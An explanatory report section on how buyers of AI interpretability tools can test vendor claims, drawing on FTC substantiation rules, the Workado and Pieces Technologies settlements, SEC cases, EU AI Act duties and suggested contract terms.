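Goodfire's assignment is probably useful, because engineers who can watch training as it happens may catch problems early. It resembles consulting more than an outside audit, and Goodfire hopes to sell its technology to the kind of company it assesses. If Goodfire or OpenAI later cites this work as evidence that a model is safe, readers will need to know who chose the tests and who could withhold the results.

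A financial interest doesn't make a result false. Goodfire's staff have published results that weaken the company's sales pitch, and they often know the tools best. GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B are openly available, so an outside group can repeat Cammarata's audit with its own criterion and a set of fake neurons, which would provide stronger evidence than endorsements.

### Has anyone been harmed?

Published tests of labels, steering and audits have found many errors, but only in experiments. None links an injury, a financial loss or a failed deployment to reliance on a wrong feature label. OpenAI's security breaches aren't an example either, because according to The Information, the company's leaders turned to Goodfire for help explaining breaches that had already happened.

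The lack of known harm is weak evidence that no harm has occurred. Companies rarely publish their failures, and a customer whose monitor misses something may never learn of it. When a failure does become public, investigators may blame the model without asking which feature somebody had trusted. There may also be little known harm because few companies have yet used feature labels to make important decisions. If so, the record so far is a poor guide to what would happen if more companies started to.

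## What a seller must be able to prove, and what a buyer can ask for

In the United States, a seller can break advertising law even if its claim has harmed nobody and later turns out to be true. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and it expects companies to have evidence for an objective claim before they publish it. In its policy statement on the subject, the FTC (1984) explains that an objective claim implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it, and that customers would be less likely to rely on the claim if they knew the seller had none.

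How much evidence is reasonable depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of getting evidence and the amount that experts consider enough. A vendor whose tool checks medical models therefore needs more evidence than a vendor whose tool helps students explore a small language model. A seller who advertises that "tests prove" a claim needs tests that do prove it.

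If a seller makes a claim without enough evidence, gathering evidence later doesn't undo the violation. The FTC may still consider that evidence when deciding whether to bring a case or how strict an order should be. A buyer can apply the same standard by asking what evidence the vendor had on the day it published the claim.

### Measurable claims and statements of ambition

Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2025), a law firm's guide, says sellers need this support for claims that are measurable or can otherwise be proved true or false. They don't need evidence for puffery, which the advertisers' trade association ANA (2024) describes as obvious exaggeration, boasting and other claims that can't be measured. The first and third examples in this table are invented, and the other two are Goodfire's wording from earlier sections.

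| Wording | Kind of statement | What the seller should have |
|---|---|---|
| "Catches 93% of harmful sessions" | Measurable | Results on sessions like the customer's |
| "Without affecting performance, latency or cost" | Measurable, although it has no number | Before-and-after measurements of all three |
| "We hope to explain every decision a model makes" | Ambition | A sincere intention |
| "From alchemy to precision engineering" | Probably puffery | Nothing, if it stands alone |

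Whether a phrase needs evidence can depend on its context. "Surgical precision" is a boast on a billboard, but when it appears next to a chart of test scores before and after steering, a reader could reasonably take it to mean that the edit has no side effects. The FTC expects sellers to have evidence for reasonable interpretations of what they imply.

Vague promises are convenient for a vendor because the law may not require any evidence for them. A buyer can ask the vendor to rewrite such a promise as a testable claim and put it in the contract. If the vendor refuses, the buyer should give the original promise no weight.

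### Workado's 98% accuracy

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, mainly to marketers, students and other writers. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and charged $49 a month for unlimited use. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built the model behind the detector nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and published it with their test results. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

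Workado took its figure from the students' tests on academic text, although its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. The students' best accuracy on non-academic text, which included both human and AI writing, was 74.5%. The model correctly identified only 53.2% of the AI-written texts in that category.

The FTC then mistakenly gave 53% as the detector's accuracy rate in its April 2025 press release and compared the detector to a coin toss in its complaint. A coin toss would wrongly flag half of the human-written texts. If the 74.5% overall accuracy and the 53.2% accuracy on AI-written text come from the same test, and people wrote half of the texts, the detector correctly passed 2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8% of the human writing and wrongly flagged about 4%. Workado's claim still went far beyond its evidence, but a buyer who read only the press release would have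 misunderstood how the detector fails.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and in August 2025 the FTC voted 3–0 to approve the final order. The *Decision and Order* imposes no fine. It lasts at least 20 years and forbids Workado from making claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also keep that evidence, along with any results that contradict the claim, and email its customers about the settlement.

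Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing as well, but the FTC declined because it considered the order sufficient. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), an earlier version of the order would have made Workado post a description of its evidence on its website. The final order refers to that provision by name but doesn't contain it, so customers still have to ask for the evidence.

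A vendor of probes could easily make the same error as Workado, though Workado wasn't selling interpretability. The vendor might quote a detection rate published for one model and one kind of text, then sell the probe to a customer with a different model and different texts.

### Pieces Technologies and the one-in-100,000 error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sold software that uses AI to summarise hospital patients' records. It advertised a severe hallucination rate below one in 100,000. In 2024, the Texas attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

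Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a settlement under the state's consumer protection law. According to the National Law Review, the law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the settlement included none. For five years, Pieces' marketing must include clear disclosures about its performance metrics and benchmarks. Under the Texas statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Voluntary Compliance*, a breach of such an assurance counts as initial evidence that the company violated the law. Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in September 2025, but the assurance covers Pieces' successors.

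Pieces denied wrongdoing. In a statement quoted by Alder in The HIPAA Journal, the company said that the settlement concerned only how it reported hallucination rates and did not mention the safety of its products. It also said that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations by severity. The lack of a common system is a reasonable defence against the charge of breaking a standard, but it also makes the advertised number harder to interpret, because a company can lower its rate of "severe" errors by calling fewer errors severe. Interpretability vendors can likewise choose their own definitions of "interpretable feature" and "correct label", so a buyer needs the definition as well as the number.

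A rate this low also takes a very large test to support. If the true rate is r and the errors are independent, the chance of finding no severe errors in n summaries is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 1/100,000, that chance falls to 5% only when n is about 300,000. A tester would have to check that many summaries without finding a severe error to be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. By the same formula, supporting a claim that a detector's false positive rate is "below 0.1%" takes about 3,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

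### Statements to investors

Goodfire and many of its competitors are private companies, but they still have duties to the people who buy their shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Exempt Offerings* that antifraud rules cover all securities transactions, including those exempt from public registration. A company is responsible for false or misleading statements that it makes or that others make on its behalf, whether written or spoken, so a founder's remarks in a pitch meeting can matter as much as the slides.

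A statement can also mislead by leaving something out. Many start-ups raise money privately under Regulation D. Its text in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, includes a reminder to add any facts needed to keep the required information from misleading investors. Suppose a vendor tells investors that its steering tool made a model refuse 96% of unsafe prompts, but omits that the model also refused 68% of harmless ones. The first number is true, but an investor would get the wrong idea of the product.

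Rule 10b-5, the main federal securities fraud rule, requires intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness, whereas the FTC can act against a company that sincerely believed an unsupported advertising claim. Rule 10b-5 covers shares in private companies too, but these companies face less enforcement. Pollman (2021) argues in *Private Company Lies* that large parts of US capital markets get relatively little scrutiny for fraud. Investors therefore can't assume that a regulator has checked a funding announcement.

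The SEC (2024) settled two cases about investment advisers' claims to use AI. Delphia said its AI learned from clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big", but the SEC found that it didn't have the capabilities it claimed. The SEC also found that Global Predictions falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and misrepresented its "expert AI-driven forecasts". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. The SEC censured both firms and ordered them to stop violating the rules. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

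These cases are only a partial guide for an interpretability company. Some of the charges rested on rules for investment advisers, which don't apply to a software vendor. Goodfire also clearly has the technology it describes, so the harder question is how well it works, as it was with Workado and Pieces.

None of these four companies sold an interpretability product, and there appears to have been no public enforcement case about one, so it is unclear how much evidence a regulator would demand for a claim such as "this feature represents deception". The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in May 2025 that evidence standards for AI performance claims were still developing and would probably require information about a model's training and testing.

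### High-risk systems in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets duties for high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used for hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate throughout their life, and the provider must state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires them to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, its known risks, the conditions that could affect its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.

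These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. A bank that signs a three-year contract now should still plan for them.

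Suppose a bank uses a language model to score loan applications, and its software displays the feature "stable employment" next to each approval. The label doesn't show how often the model rejects people who would have repaid, or whether it makes more mistakes with older applicants. It may not even explain the approval, since a feature can be active without affecting the model's decision.

Displaying a feature could contribute to compliance by helping staff interpret the output, if the bank shows that changing the feature changes the decision and measures how often the feature's label is right. The bank would still need accuracy figures for the complete system.

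Article 25 gives the buyer some leverage, because the provider of a high-risk system and a supplier of its tools or components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This could cover a vendor whose probe is part of the bank's system, though many free and open-source components are exempt. A vendor that only helps researchers study the model before release has a weaker connection to the finished system, and the bank should take legal advice on whether the article applies.

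### Documents and contract terms to request

The FTC's order binds only Workado, but any buyer can use its list of test records as a checklist. The list covers the test protocol, the reasons for choosing the metrics, the data and their sources, the number of cases in each class, and any differences between how the company processed its training and test data. It also covers the steps the company took to keep training examples out of the test, why the test suits the expected use, and the statistical analysis, including confusion matrices (tables that count each kind of right and wrong answer).

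For an interpretability product, a buyer can ask for

- the test set, with the origin of each case and the people or models that labelled it
- results for a prompt, a plain probe or a fine-tuned model on the same cases, with the effort spent on tuning each
- counts of hits, misses and false alarms at the threshold the customer will use, both for each stage and for the whole system
- the exact versions of the model, dictionary, labels and probe, with notice before the vendor retrains or relabels anything
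- a new test after every model update, at the vendor's expense if the vendor made the update
- permission for outsiders to test the product and publish what they find.

A vendor may have good reasons to refuse the first request. The test set may contain another customer's private data, and a public test set loses its value once developers train on it. The vendor can instead describe the set in detail, share a small sample and let an outside tester hold the rest. The buyer should also supply cases of its own that the vendor hasn't seen. With the counts from the third item, the buyer can recalculate precision for the share of harmful cases in its own data.

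If the contract promises 90% recall, the buyer and the seller need to agree on how to check it. A detector with a true recall of exactly 90% will score below 90% on about half of all tests, just by chance. They could instead agree to test the detector on 400 harmful cases and set the pass mark at 87%. A detector with a true recall of 90% would then pass about 98% of the time, while one with a true recall of 84% would pass only about 5%. The false positive rate needs its own limit, because a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. The contract should also say what happens after a failure, such as a month to fix the detector followed by a refund.

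Contract terms about versions matter because a vendor can withdraw a product quickly, as Goodfire did with Ember's API. A customer whose software depends on one feature could ask for a copy of the dictionary and the probe, or for a year's access to the old version after the vendor replaces it. The contract should also define "model update" to include fine-tuning and changes to the number format that a model uses to save memory, since both can alter activations while the product's name stays the same.

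Some software licences forbid customers from publishing test results, so a buyer should check for this before signing. A fair compromise gives the vendor 30 days to point out factual errors and remove confidential details, but no right to block an unfavourable result. Apollo Research has similar protection in its agreement with OpenAI.

A research agent such as Silico can try many analyses and present the best one, so the contract should also let the customer keep the full log of experiments, including the failures. A statistician can then use the log to judge how impressive the reported result is.

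A company commissioning a seven-figure project can negotiate all of these terms, while a subscriber at $1,000 a month will probably have to accept the standard contract. The subscriber can still buy a single month, test the product and an ordinary coding agent on the same problems with known answers, and cancel if the product does no better.
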